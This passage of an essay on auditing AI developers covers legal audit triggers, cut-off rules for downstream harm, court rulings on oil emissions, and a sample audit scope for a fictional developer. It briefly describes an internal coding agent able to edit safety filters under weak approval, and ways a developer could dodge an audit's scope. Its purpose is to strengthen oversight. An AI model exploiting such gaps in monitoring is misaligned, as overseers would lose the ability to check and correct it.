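|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: 45 million EU users | No, if only search users count | No | No |
| AI Act: 10²⁵ operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act: 10,000 EU business users | No, its customers are consumers | No | Probably not, without registered users |
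| US states: 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | No | Yes | No, its revenue is too low |

Finch has by far the most known users but might avoid every automatic trigger. The DSA regulates particular kinds of service, so 60 million people talking to a chatbot don't necessarily count. If 45 million of them used its search function, those users would count, even if the riskiest conversations stayed the same. The Commission could try to designate Finch's model under the AI Act because of its impact, but Finch would reply that the definition of systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities and that its model lacks them.

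The US laws and the AI Act cover Granite even though it has few customers. This seems right, since one of those customers might run a waterworks. But Granite's auditor in Illinois would compare the company's conduct with its own framework and might never visit the waterworks. The trigger would pick out a company that deserves attention, while the required scope of the audit would omit the place where people could be hurt.

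Harbour meets California's compute threshold but not its revenue threshold. The law requires both, so Harbour is not a large frontier developer. The AI Act requires only one of its tests to be met, and Harbour's compute is enough. Brundage and colleagues' estimate implies that the most basic kind of audit would cost Harbour up to $600,000, or 1.2% of its annual revenue. Although there is a reasonable case for sparing small companies the expense of an audit, this seems affordable for a company whose model anyone can copy.

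Harbour's own user count would be nearly useless as a measure of its model's reach, because others run the model. If a search engine with 50 million EU users adopted the model, the DSA would apply to the search engine and not to Harbour. An auditor of the search engine could test its answers, but Harbour would have no duty under the DSA to explain how it trained the model.

A better set of triggers would require an initial assessment when any one of several criteria is met. Wide use would bring in Finch, high capability would bring in Granite and Harbour, and access to critical systems would bring in the waterworks operator, which has only twelve users and would not meet any size test in the table. The disadvantage is that more companies would need assessing, including some that turned out to pose little risk. A short initial assessment could exempt those companies before they paid for a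 full audit.

### National rules for a worldwide service

The DSA applies when a company offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it covers both US platforms and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. Only users in the EU count towards the threshold. A service with a billion users worldwide but 40 million in the EU would not need a yearly DSA audit.

If every country or bloc sets its own high threshold, a large service can stay below all of them. For example, if ten markets each required an audit at 45 million users, a service with 30 million users in each would not need an audit in any of them, despite having 300 million users in total. A country of five million people couldn't use the same number, so it would need a percentage of its population or a trigger based on capability.

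The AI Act's business-user test has a similar limit, because it counts only businesses established in the EU. A Canadian company that built a model into medical software and sold it to European patients would not count towards the 10,000, even if a million of those patients lived in France. Location can also be hard to establish, because people can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to connect from another country. In the Stripchat case, the court held that the Commission did not have to analyse VPN use when the company had not done so itself.

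Compute avoids these problems because a training run uses the same number of operations wherever the computers are, so several countries could more easily agree on it as a measure. They would still have to agree on who can inspect the compute records, and a developer in one country may refuse to show them to an auditor from another.

A national audit can help people elsewhere if it examines something that the whole service shares. If an Illinois auditor finds that a developer skipped a promised safety test, the finding also matters to users in Kenya, who will be able to read the published summary. The benefit is less certain when a company can change its product in just one market. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after failing to assess its risks before launch, but the DSA did not require it to withdraw the programme anywhere else.

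## Where can an auditor stop following the effects?

Legal triggers determine which companies need an audit, but the auditor still has to decide how far to follow a system's effects. Suppose a hospital buys software that recommends which emergency patients can go home. An integrator built it on another company's general-purpose model. The software recommends discharging a man whose chest pain is the start of a heart attack. The doctor agrees, and the man collapses at home. He survives but needs constant care, so his wife quits her job as a bookkeeper. Her employer then misses a tax deadline and pays a fine. A year later, researchers train another model on the hospital's records, which still include a note that the man was fit to leave.

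All of these effects follow from one recommendation, but few people would want a safety auditor to investigate the tax fine. Tracing every effect would also never end. If each affected person or system affects eight others, there are 4,096 of them at the fourth step, and an auditor who spent a working day on each would need more than 18 years. She needs a cut-off rule, a stated test for which distant effects she may leave out. She should choose it before she sees any results, because a company that picks the rule afterwards can pick one that excludes unfavorable findings.

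She could base the rule on control, causal contribution, foreseeability, materiality or intended operating conditions. Each leads to a different answer about the heart attack and what came after it.

### Control, and how accountants handle its limits

Under a control test, the auditor includes whatever the audited company can change. If she is auditing the model's developer, she includes the training, the built-in safeguards and the terms on which the developer sells access. She leaves out the doctor's habits, because the doctor works for the hospital. The test is easy to apply because she can find most of what she needs in contracts and permissions. But it also lets a company narrow its audit by handing the dangerous part of the work to someone else.

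Greenhouse-gas accountants sort a company's emissions by whether it controls the source, but they also count emissions from sources it doesn't control. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of its products. A car maker's scope 3 therefore includes the exhaust from cars it has already sold.

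An AI developer could keep similar accounts. The first would cover harm from its own tests and its staff's use of the system, the second harm connected with services it buys, and the third harm through customers' products, including the heart attack. The hospital would record the same heart attack in its first account. Carbon accountants accept this overlap because both companies might be able to reduce the emissions, but it means different companies' totals can't be added together. Scope 3 figures also tend to be the least reliable because a company depends on others for the data, as an AI developer would depend on the hospital.

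Accountants have another way to handle subcontractors. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. If the company relies on a subcontractor, such as a cloud host, the accountant can use the inclusive method and also examine the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the accountant leaves those controls out, but the report describes what the subcontractor does and which controls the company assumes the subcontractor has.

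An auditor of the discharge software could carve out the model in this way. Her report might state her assumption that the developer tests the model's medical advice before every update. The hospital could then look for that test in the developer's own audit report and, if it was missing, discover the gap before it affected a patient. A SOC 2 report can also list what customers must do, and here the list should include having a doctor check each recommendation.

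The inclusive method would give the hospital more confidence, but it needs the developer's cooperation, and a developer with thousands of integrators won't want to take part in an audit for each one. Carve-outs will probably be normal for small integrators, and they are acceptable if the report states the assumptions where the hospital will read them.

### Did the software make a difference, and could anyone have known?

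Under a causal test, the auditor includes an effect if the system contributed to it. Suppose doctors working alone wrongly send home 20 of every 1,000 heart-attack patients, and doctors using the software send home 26. The net increase of six could combine 14 patients whom the software endangered with eight whom it saved, so the auditor should look for both groups. Even then, she can't be sure that any particular patient who was sent home was one of the 14.

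The contribution also depends on what the doctor is there to do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, lists the roles a human can have in an AI system. One is to correct its mistakes, and another is to be a "warm body". A hospital may believe that its doctor corrects the system's mistakes when the night shift is too busy for the doctor to do more than be present.

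An auditor who uses causation as the only test can exclude very few effects. Without the bad recommendation, the wife would have kept her job and her employer would have filed its taxes on time, so the audit would have to count both the job loss and the late filing.

The auditor can narrow the list to effects the developer could foresee. A developer can predict that someone will use a general model for medical decisions and that some of its recommendations will be wrong, but it can't usefully predict a bookkeeper's tax deadline. However, a company that never asks its customers what they do can foresee very little, so the auditor should count whatever it could have learnt with reasonable effort, for instance by reading the integrator's website. She should also list the foreseeable effects before the audit, since almost any accident looks predictable once it has happened.

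### Size and setting

In financial auditing, an error is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A missing £500 million is material to a bank, unlike a missing £50. The hospital has to decide whether to keep, restrict or abandon the discharge software, so an effect is material to its audit if knowing about it could change that decision.

Safety engineers commonly judge size by combining severity with frequency. Khlaaf's grid, adapted from a US military standard, has four levels of severity and five of frequency. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier trained on data that represents some groups poorly may miss a cancer on non-white skin. Khlaaf puts this hazard in the second-highest level of both severity and frequency. The heart attack would be in the top level for severity, which includes permanent total disability. Its frequency is much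 harder to judge, and Khlaaf describes estimating the probability of AI failures as an open problem.

A materiality threshold can also mislead an auditor who applies it one site at a time. One wrong discharge every two years may look like bad luck at a single hospital, but the same rate across 1,000 hospitals would be 500 a year. An auditor of the developer or the integrator should apply the threshold to all the hospitals together.

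The last test, the operational design domain, comes from self-driving cars and describes the specific conditions in which an automated system is meant to work properly. A car that can drive safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf argues that AI auditors mostly test a system's general properties without defining such conditions, and that without them the safety of a general model is impossible to assess because it has so many uses. Nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

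Khlaaf's adaptation describes an AI system's conditions under five headings: its application, the people involved, the points at which harm could enter or leave the system, the characteristics of people it might treat unfairly, and the assets at stake. Assessors then work through the combinations to look for hazards. For a general model, they do a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

The conditions for the discharge software might be that patients are adults in an emergency department with complete records, and that a doctor reads every recommendation. A company that treated these conditions as the limit of the audit would say that any harm to a nine-year-old was out of scope. It could also write the conditions so narrowly that almost every failure was out of scope. That would defeat the purpose of the method, since Khlaaf also wants assessors to work out how a system might leave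 its safe conditions. The auditor can check whether anything enforces the conditions, and software that refuses to run for patients under 18 is much better evidence of that than a sentence in the manual.

A system can do harm even when it runs in its intended conditions and works exactly as its designers meant it to. If the hospital wanted the software to free beds quickly, the software might send home patients whom a cautious doctor would have kept overnight.

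For an audit of the model's developer, the five tests give these results:

| Effect | Control | Causal contribution | Foreseeability | Materiality | Intended conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software recommends discharge | In | In | In | In | In, if the developer allows medical use |
| The doctor agrees without checking | Out | In, if doctors check less when they have the software | In | In | Out, if the terms require a check |
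| The man's wife gives up her job | Out | In | In, since serious illness often costs families income | Probably out | Out |
| Her employer pays a tax fine | Out | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Another model learns from the uncorrected note | Out | In | In | Unknown | Out |

Control is a poor cut-off on its own because it excludes the doctor, who had the last chance to prevent the harm. Causation alone is also a poor cut-off because it includes too much. A better rule is to include an effect if the system plausibly contributes to it and it could be material. If the auditor doesn't know the effect's size, she asks questions to find out. She can test for foreseeable effects in advance but has to watch for others later, and she can use the operating conditions to organise the tests. Control determines who has to act on the findings, much as the International Finance Corporation separates what a client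 must examine from what it must fix.

### Two courts on the effects of oil

Environmental lawyers have argued over the same tests, and the highest courts of the UK and the US reached opposite results within a year.

The British case, *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), concerned a plan to extract oil from six wells in Surrey over 20 years. The county council first advised the developer to consider the warming that the oil would cause, but later accepted an assessment that covered only the greenhouse gases from the site itself. Sarah Finch, a local resident, argued that the assessment should also have covered the gases from burning the oil. She lost in two lower courts, then won in the Supreme Court by three votes to two.

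Everyone in the case agreed that refineries would process the oil and people would eventually burn it. There was an established way to estimate the emissions, and the council had used it in its own evidence. The majority concluded that refining the oil did not break the causal link and that the emissions were effects of the project wherever they occurred, which seemed "plain" to Lord Leggatt.

Opponents feared that this would lead to a flood of claims about downstream effects. *The Downstream Effects of Finch* (Essex Court Chambers, 2025) says the majority acknowledged this worry. A lower-court judge had asked whether a steelworks would now have to assess the emissions of every car and aircraft made from its steel. The Supreme Court answered that steel has many possible uses, so an assessor might reasonably decide that no meaningful estimate was possible. Oil did not require such guesswork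 because its use was known.

In dissent, Lord Sales argued that central government deals with downstream emissions through national policy and that a local planning authority should not take over that decision. He also read "effects of the project" more narrowly than the majority did.

The American case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, bound for refineries on the Gulf Coast. The federal rail regulator wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, which noted that the line could lead to more drilling at one end and more refining at the other but did not fully analyse either. An appeals court overturned the approval for that reason, and the US Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's ruling by eight votes to none. The justices split five to three over the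 reasoning, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025).

The five-justice majority held that a regulator need not study a separate project just because it is foreseeable or would not be built without the project under review. The regulator might still have to consider distant effects of the project under review, such as run-off from the railway harming fish many miles down a river. But if a new road leads someone to build houses beside it, the regulator can leave out the effects of the houses. The rail regulator also had no authority over wells or refineries. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, read the ruling as letting an agency leave out other projects that are separate in time or space, or outside the agency's control.

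| | Finch | Seven County |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed effects | Emissions from burning the wells' oil | More drilling and refining at the two ends of a railway |
| Was foreseeability enough? | Certainty and a workable estimate were enough | No |
| Did control matter? | The majority did not require it | Yes |
| Who draws the line? | The law, which had one right answer on these facts | The agency, if its choice is reasonable |

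The rulings differ partly because the wells would produce the oil that people burned, while the railway would only carry it. The American majority was also worried about delay. The regulator approved the railway in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the court ruled in May 2025. In 2023, Congress had limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages and two years. Such limits ensure that an assessment ends, but they don't help anyone decide what it should cover.

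### How far the rulings apply to AI

Neither ruling binds an AI auditor. Both courts were deciding the minimum that a public body is legally required to study before it approves a project. The American majority distinguished good practice from what a court can order. The rail regulator had forecast how many new wells the line might bring, although the court held that it didn't have to.

Before release, a general-purpose model is more like steel than oil, because its developer doesn't know what customers will make from it. The developer learns of a specific use when an integrator signs a contract to use the model for hospital discharges. If the finished product makes two million recommendations a year and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer can expect about 200 dangerous recommendations a year, even though it can't predict which patients will receive them. The reasoning in *Finch* then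 supports including them in the audit. An effect that could only be guessed at release may be easy to estimate six months later, so an AI auditor, unlike the planners of an oil well, has to review the cut-off.

A developer might rely on *Seven County* to argue that the discharge software is a separate project by another company. That argument would be fair for a fault in the integrator's billing screen, which resembles the houses beside the road. A dangerous recommendation written by the model is closer to the run-off, because it came from the developer's product and passed through the integrator's software on its way to the patient. Some cases will fall in between, since the integrator's instructions may have helped shape the recommendation.

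The American court's argument about control could widen an AI audit. The rail regulator can't close a refinery, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it or cut off a customer, as Anthropic did to the Argentine firm Belo. A developer that publishes its weights can't do either to existing copies. Under this reasoning, the auditor would follow the effects of a hosted model further than those of a published one, although the same mistake by either would be equally dangerous to patients.

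A common but weak excuse for leaving out downstream harm is that customers would have bought a similar product elsewhere. The UK Supreme Court cited estimates that each barrel of oil left in the ground reduces the amount burnt worldwide by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels, so other producers replace only part of it. The excuse is even weaker for an AI model, because a rival's model might not have made the same mistake about the man's chest pain.

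### How broad should an audit be?

Brundage and colleagues want audits to focus on risks where harm can be linked directly to something an AI company did or failed to do. They leave out slower changes in society that they call structural risks, such as economic upheaval, greater dependence on electricity, and the loss of skills. They compared their four risk categories with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that the categories covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm.

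That is decent evidence that the categories cover reported incidents, but it can't show that structural risks are unimportant, because people report events that happen at a particular time. If the hospital's doctors slowly forget how to recognise a heart attack without the software, there may never be a specific event to report.

The best defence of the narrow scope, which resembles Lord Sales's dissent, is that an auditor inside one company can't measure the whole industry's effect on employment, and that governments are better placed to decide how to respond. Brundage and colleagues don't oppose auditing structural risks, and they say companies could usefully disclose information about them. Some structural risks also have local effects that an auditor can measure. Every few months, the hospital could have its doctors assess practice cases without the software. If they missed 20 in 1,000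 before the hospital bought it and 35 in 1,000 two years later, the auditor could report a loss of skill at that hospital.

Others think that even ordinary AI audits leave out too much. According to Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, auditors and assessors mostly look at harm to individuals once a system is in use, and pay much less attention to harm to groups and societies or harm that occurs while companies are making the system. Over 70% of the world's cobalt mining takes place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 40,000 or more children work in the mines. Companies also outsource data labelling and the rating of models' answers to low-income countries, notably Kenya. A model could pass every test of its answers and still depend on this labour.

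Cobalt also goes into laptops, so one could object that the mines are not a problem for AI auditors in particular. Thomas and colleagues reply that AI companies should then use the methods other industries already have for checking suppliers, and adapt them where AI adds something new, such as the energy used in training. They admit that, for AI's upstream harms, most of these methods are still immature or badly applied.

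The carve-out method is a workable compromise. An AI safety auditor has no special skill in inspecting mines, but her report can say that she did not examine them, name the specialist who did, or say that nobody has. Data labelling should be harder to carve out. A developer that hires a labelling firm and negotiates the price is more directly connected to the workers than to the hospital's patients, so a test based on direct links doesn't by itself justify leaving the workers out. None of Brundage and colleagues' four categories mentions them. This must be because the proposed audits are about safety and security. Limiting the subject in that way is legitimate, but it is different from setting a cut-off for distant effects.

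### The dentist's paperwork

In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, AI policy writer Dean Ball criticises state laws, such as Colorado's SB 205, that would make businesses assess an AI system for discrimination before using it. He accepts that this may be reasonable for a bank that builds a model to predict whether borrowers will repay. The model does one job, old lending data may well reflect past discrimination, and the bank is already planning a large project.

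Ball then imagines a dentist who asks a general model to help with invoices. Within a minute, the model completes the forms, designs a new office system and produces a pricing plan with a projected revenue increase of 11% to 14%. The plan could affect what different groups of patients pay, so the dentist must write an assessment that describes the intended uses. But the dentist doesn't yet know what the model can do, and can't use it in the practice to find out until the assessment is finished. Ball expects such rules to make companies centralise decisions about AI, watch their staff more closely and stick with outdated plans to avoid new paperwork.

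Ball and Khlaaf both start from the fact that a general model has too many uses for anyone to assess them all. Khlaaf concludes that assessors should examine each intended use, while Ball concludes that the law should exempt these models altogether.

Ball's objection is strong against any rule that makes every small business predict everything a model might do, but weaker against a rule with a sensible cut-off. Such a rule could require no assessment for filling in invoices that a receptionist checks. The pricing plan affects nobody until the dentist adopts it, so that would be a natural time to assess it. If the law's definition of deployment allowed it, the dentist could first try the plan on old records without changing what anyone pays. One reader replied to Ball that changing a business so much without understanding the system would be irresponsible in any case. Ball could answer that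 staff will gradually move from invoices to prices without noticing that they have passed the cut-off, which is a real difficulty for any rule based on intended use.

Ball also proposes that these laws cover only intentional discrimination. That would be a bad cut-off for the hospital. If the discharge software missed more heart attacks in women because its developers had trained it mostly on men's symptoms, nobody would have intended the result, so the law would give nobody a reason to look for it.

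Ball objects to the paperwork for businesses that use AI. He is also listed as a co-author of Brundage and colleagues' proposal to audit AI developers, though according to the paper, co-authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. An audit of the developer would spare the dentist most of the work, but it wouldn't show whether the new prices were fair, because the developer has never seen them.

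## How would a reach-based scope be written for a frontier model?

An auditor who has chosen a cut-off rule still has to name the systems and customers she will examine. Suppose she is auditing a fictional developer called Alder. Its chat product has 200 million weekly users, and 40,000 businesses pay to use its model. It also sells an agent that can open a customer's files and browse the web. Its engineers use a coding agent that it does not sell.

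The scope for Alder combines published proposals and is not an existing standard. Most of the plan for examining the developer and keeping the findings up to date comes from Brundage and colleagues. They leave out companies that only use a model, so the plan for Alder's customers goes further than theirs, and the customer numbers are based on judgement and arithmetic.

| Tier | What it contains | How the auditor chooses | How she examines it |
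|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything Alder runs itself | She includes all of it | Months of tests, records and interviews |
| 2 | The 300 largest customers, plus 12 in critical uses | By traffic, and by what a failure could do | Remote reviews of the 300, visits to the 12 |
| 3 | 299 of the other 39,688 customers | At random | A one-day review of each |

### Everything Alder runs itself

Alder can open all its own systems to the auditor, and a fault in one could affect millions of people, so she includes every one. Her list covers the chat product, the model that businesses use, both agents, models in training, test environments and the computers that store the weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may also have moved a customised model to a customer-controlled data centre. If Alder has done this for a bank, that copy belongs on the list, even if Alder can no longer see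 how the bank uses it.

The coding agent has no customers, but it can edit the filters that protect the chat product's users. The auditor asks which code the agent can change and who approves the changes. If engineers approve 99% of changes within a minute, the approval step offers little protection. She tests what Alder's commercial agent can reach as well as what Alder permits it to do.

This tier needs at least the moderate level of assurance, because an audit at the limited level covers only one system. At the moderate level, the auditor repeats some of Alder's own tests to see whether the results match. She also compares statistical patterns in the answers to check that customers are getting the model she tested. She needs versions of the models without safeguards to learn how much harm the models could do if their safeguards failed.

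Alder has to agree not to read, keep or train on her test questions without permission. She can hide distinctive text among them. If a later model recognises it, that is evidence that the questions leaked into its training.

### Customers chosen by size and by stakes

The 300 customers who send the most requests are fewer than 1% of the total. If they account for 70% of business traffic, the auditor can cover most of the exposures among business customers by examining only those 300. She reads each customer's contract, compares its logs with what the customer says it does, and tests its live product. If the customer is an integrator, she also examines a few organisations that use its software.

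Ranking customers by traffic would miss a waterworks with twelve users, so the auditor looks for smaller customers where a failure could seriously injure people or interrupt an essential service, and where the model's output can affect that service. Alder's sales records may list a customer only as "utility", so she searches for accounts that belong to hospitals, power companies and emergency services, and asks what they use the model for.

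Suppose she finds 40 candidates, and 28 use the model only to draft letters. Those 28 go back into the general pool. The other 12 join this tier regardless of their traffic, and she visits each one because staff habits may determine whether anyone catches a mistake.

### Why the sample has 299 customers

Reviewing each of the remaining 39,688 customers for one day would take a single auditor about 180 years, so she draws a random sample. Suppose she wants to know whether customers let the agent delete records without anyone's approval. If 1% of them do, each random pick has a 99% chance of missing the fault, and n picks all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. She wants that probability to be no more than 5%:

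0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She rounds up to 299. The reasoning is the same as for a model's failure rate, with customers in place of test questions. Because she never picks the same customer twice, 297 would be enough, but the difference is trivial. She would need a sample of about the same size if Alder had 400,000 smaller customers.

Rarer faults are likely to escape:

| Customers with the fault | Chance that the 299 include at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
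|---|---|---|
| 397 (1%) | 95% | Just under 300 |
| 40 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,900 |
| 4 (0.01%) | 3% | About 21,000 |
| 1 | 0.75% | About 37,700 |

The last row shows why the auditor can't rely on random sampling to find critical customers. If her search misses a thirteenth critical customer, the sample will almost certainly miss it too.

If a one-day review catches a fault only half the time, her chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of customers drops from 95% to 78%, and she would need to sample 598 customers to get back to 95%. If she finds the fault at one of the 299 customers, she shouldn't treat it as an isolated case, because her best estimate is that about 130 customers in the pool have the same fault, and the true number could plausibly be around 600.

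To find rarer faults, she needs access to information about all 39,688 accounts. Alder's records can show which accounts have turned on the agent's power to delete files, and its request logs can show which ones use it heavily. She also needs integrators' tool-call logs.

Suppose 40 customers have the fault, and an automated search of these records flags 600 accounts, including 35 of the 40. She would find far more of the 40 by examining those 600 accounts than by examining a random sample of 2,900, which would include only about three of them on average. But the search finds only the problems she specifies, so she still needs the random sample to discover ones she didn't expect.

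### What the scope statement says

Readers need to know what the auditors examined and how far they can rely on the findings. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report this. An audit card describes who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, the auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

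Staufer and colleagues used these headings to score 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025. Only seven reports specified the evaluators' access or resources. Three covered matters such as how the company selected its evaluators or what conflicts of interest they had, but even these reports mostly described people hired for comparison with the AI. None stated what would make its findings obsolete. The scores measure disclosure, so a report that openly described a poor evaluation could score well.

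Brundage and colleagues would also have the report give a reason for each exclusion, such as a lack of resources, a risk that doesn't apply, or a refusal of access. A short version of Alder's statement might read:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Period and versions | January to June; model versions 4.1 and 4.2 |
| Included | All systems that Alder runs, including unreleased models and test environments; the 300 largest customers; 12 customers in critical uses; a random 299 of the other 39,688 |
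| Risks | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harm from people's interactions with AI |
| Excluded, with reasons | Two of the 300 largest customers (refused access); staff habits at customers that the auditor does not visit (too few auditors); mining and data labelling (outside a safety and security audit, and nobody else has examined them); published weights (Alder publishes none) |
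| Assumptions | Alder's customer list is complete; logs are genuine; the live system matches the tested one |
| Evidence | Tests, network and hardware records, and interviews at Alder; contracts, logs and live tests for the largest customers; visits to the 12; one-day reviews of the sample |
| Confidence | Moderate for Alder's own systems and the 12 critical customers; limited for the largest customers. If the sample is clean, 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the smaller customers have a fault that the review can reliably detect |
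| Expiry | After one year, or earlier if a listed condition reopens the scope |

Staufer and colleagues designed their checklist for evaluations of models, and it has no question about how an auditor chose which customers to examine, so Alder's auditor should add her sampling method. The Canadian government's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED Canada), sets a useful test: readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible.

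Most readers won't see the full report. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, Alder's board would receive it, and the company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The summary should include the exclusions and confidence levels, because a hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs them as much as the board does.

### When the scope has to reopen

Brundage and colleagues describe the assessments of late 2025 as one-off snapshots, and note that companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. They propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. An auditor would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the live service and its settings.

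When a finding's conditions stop holding, the auditor would flag or downgrade it until she has reviewed it. Information security and aviation already have rules of this kind, but AI developers may update their products much more often, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. The thresholds for Alder are therefore judgements:

| Condition | Threshold | What the auditor reopens |
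|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Either agent gains a new kind of access, such as making payments | Findings about that agent and the customers who turn the tool on |
| A jump in users | 20% more weekly users in three months, or 5 million more in one language or age group | Tests of the chat product for the new users |
| A new critical sector | The first customer in a sector that the 12 don't cover, such as emergency call handling | The list of critical customers |
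| An incident | Serious harm, or a near miss that got past a safeguard | Every system and decision involved in the incident |

The threshold for users needs two parts, one for the total and one for the mix of users, because the total can hide a change in the mix. If the number of people using the chat product in a language the auditor barely tested rises from 2 million to 10 million, the total grows by only 4%, but 8 million more people are using a product whose safety in their language hasn't been properly checked.

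Reopening part of the scope doesn't cancel the whole audit. If, in March, the agent gains the power to make payments, the findings about the agent lapse, but the finding that Alder stores its weights securely can stand. Limiting the review this way saves money and makes it easier for Alder to report changes early. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors about planned changes, though they caution auditors against overreacting to them.

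To monitor the live service, the auditor could send the same 1,000 questions every day from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. If the answers shifted suddenly, she would investigate. But Brundage and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how reliably outsiders can detect changes to a model's weights, and have done little work on detecting changes to its instructions or filters. She therefore also needs Alder's change records.

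A fixed set of questions also goes out of date. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If Alder's agent learns to make payments, 1,000 questions about medicines and cyberattacks will not test whether it pays the right person.

### Customers who cannot share their records

A hospital can't simply show its patients' conversations to an auditor who works for its software supplier. Other customers may refuse to reveal how their products work. If 60 of the 299 sampled customers refuse, the chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of customers falls to about 91%, assuming the refusals are unrelated to the fault.

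That assumption is doubtful because customers with something to hide may refuse more often. Replacing them with willing customers would restore the sample size but could make the results look better than they should. The auditor should report the refusals separately and say that she doesn't know whether those customers have the fault.

Alder could reduce refusals by writing a right to audit into new contracts and renewals. The auditor can avoid much of the confidential material, for instance by testing a hospital's product with fictitious patients. Where she needs real records, she could work on the customer's premises, or a separate "clean team" could read them and pass on only its findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise documents without their sensitive details, though the auditor would have to check that the summaries kept the evidence she needed.

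Secure computing could let an auditor test a model without showing the developer her questions or seeing the developer's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside commercial use. The method isn't yet a solution for a company of Alder's size.

### Who pays and who controls the scope

At an assumed $2,000 a day, Alder's customer reviews would cost about $2.3 million:

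| Customers | Days for each | Total days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in critical uses | 10 | 120 | $240,000 |
| 300 largest | 2.5 | 750 | $1,500,000 |
| 299 in the random sample | 1 | 299 | $598,000 |

Examining Alder itself would add at least $1 million, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for moderate assurance, bringing the total to about $3.3 million. That is less than two cents per weekly user, so a developer of this size could probably afford it. A bigger concern is that the developer would be paying its own auditor.

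A developer has influence over the scope through payment and control of the information. Alder could call the coding agent a research project and leave it off the list. It could also split a large customer's traffic among five accounts so that none ranked in the top 300.

Industry proposals leave plenty of room for a reach-based scope. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for an external auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary and, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test.

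Alder's auditor can protect the scope by taking the customer list from billing records and combining accounts with the same owner. She should publish her sampling method before she sees the list, and her contract should let her widen the audit if she finds something unexpected. If Alder refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have her draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. That would be unfair if Alder refused because a hospital had to protect its patients' privacy, so somebody independent may need to settle disputes.

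The auditor also needs employees who feel free to talk to her. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The dispute shows why staff need clear rules on what they may tell an auditor and a protected way to raise concerns.

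Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first contributions. An auditor's income would then depend less on pleasing one company but could still depend on pleasing the industry, so the fund would work better if people outside the industry chose the auditors.

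A standards body, rather than individual companies, could make some decisions about scope. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates US securities firms. Tests before release would cover part of Alder's own systems, but the body would need wider powers to make Alder open its customer list or reopen an audit after an incident.

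Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It could have a second auditor repeat some of the work with the same access. If the second auditor found a critical customer that the first had missed, the overseer could investigate whether the first auditor had searched poorly or Alder had trimmed the list.

### Too few auditors

The customer reviews alone would occupy more than five people for a year. According to Formosa Deportiva, the field consists of a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. Several developers may also want audits at the same time.

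The shortage also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. For Alder's $3.3 million to stay below 15%, an audit firm would need about $22 million a year in total fees. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers, but that would let auditors depend more on each client.

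Dividing the work would help with both problems. Specialist AI evaluators could examine Alder's models and agents, security firms could test its weight storage, and accounting firms could carry out many of the one-day customer reviews. One lead auditor would have to combine the results and take responsibility for the gaps between them. The accounting firms would also need to test live products, since the EU's platform audits showed how easily an auditor can settle for checking documents.

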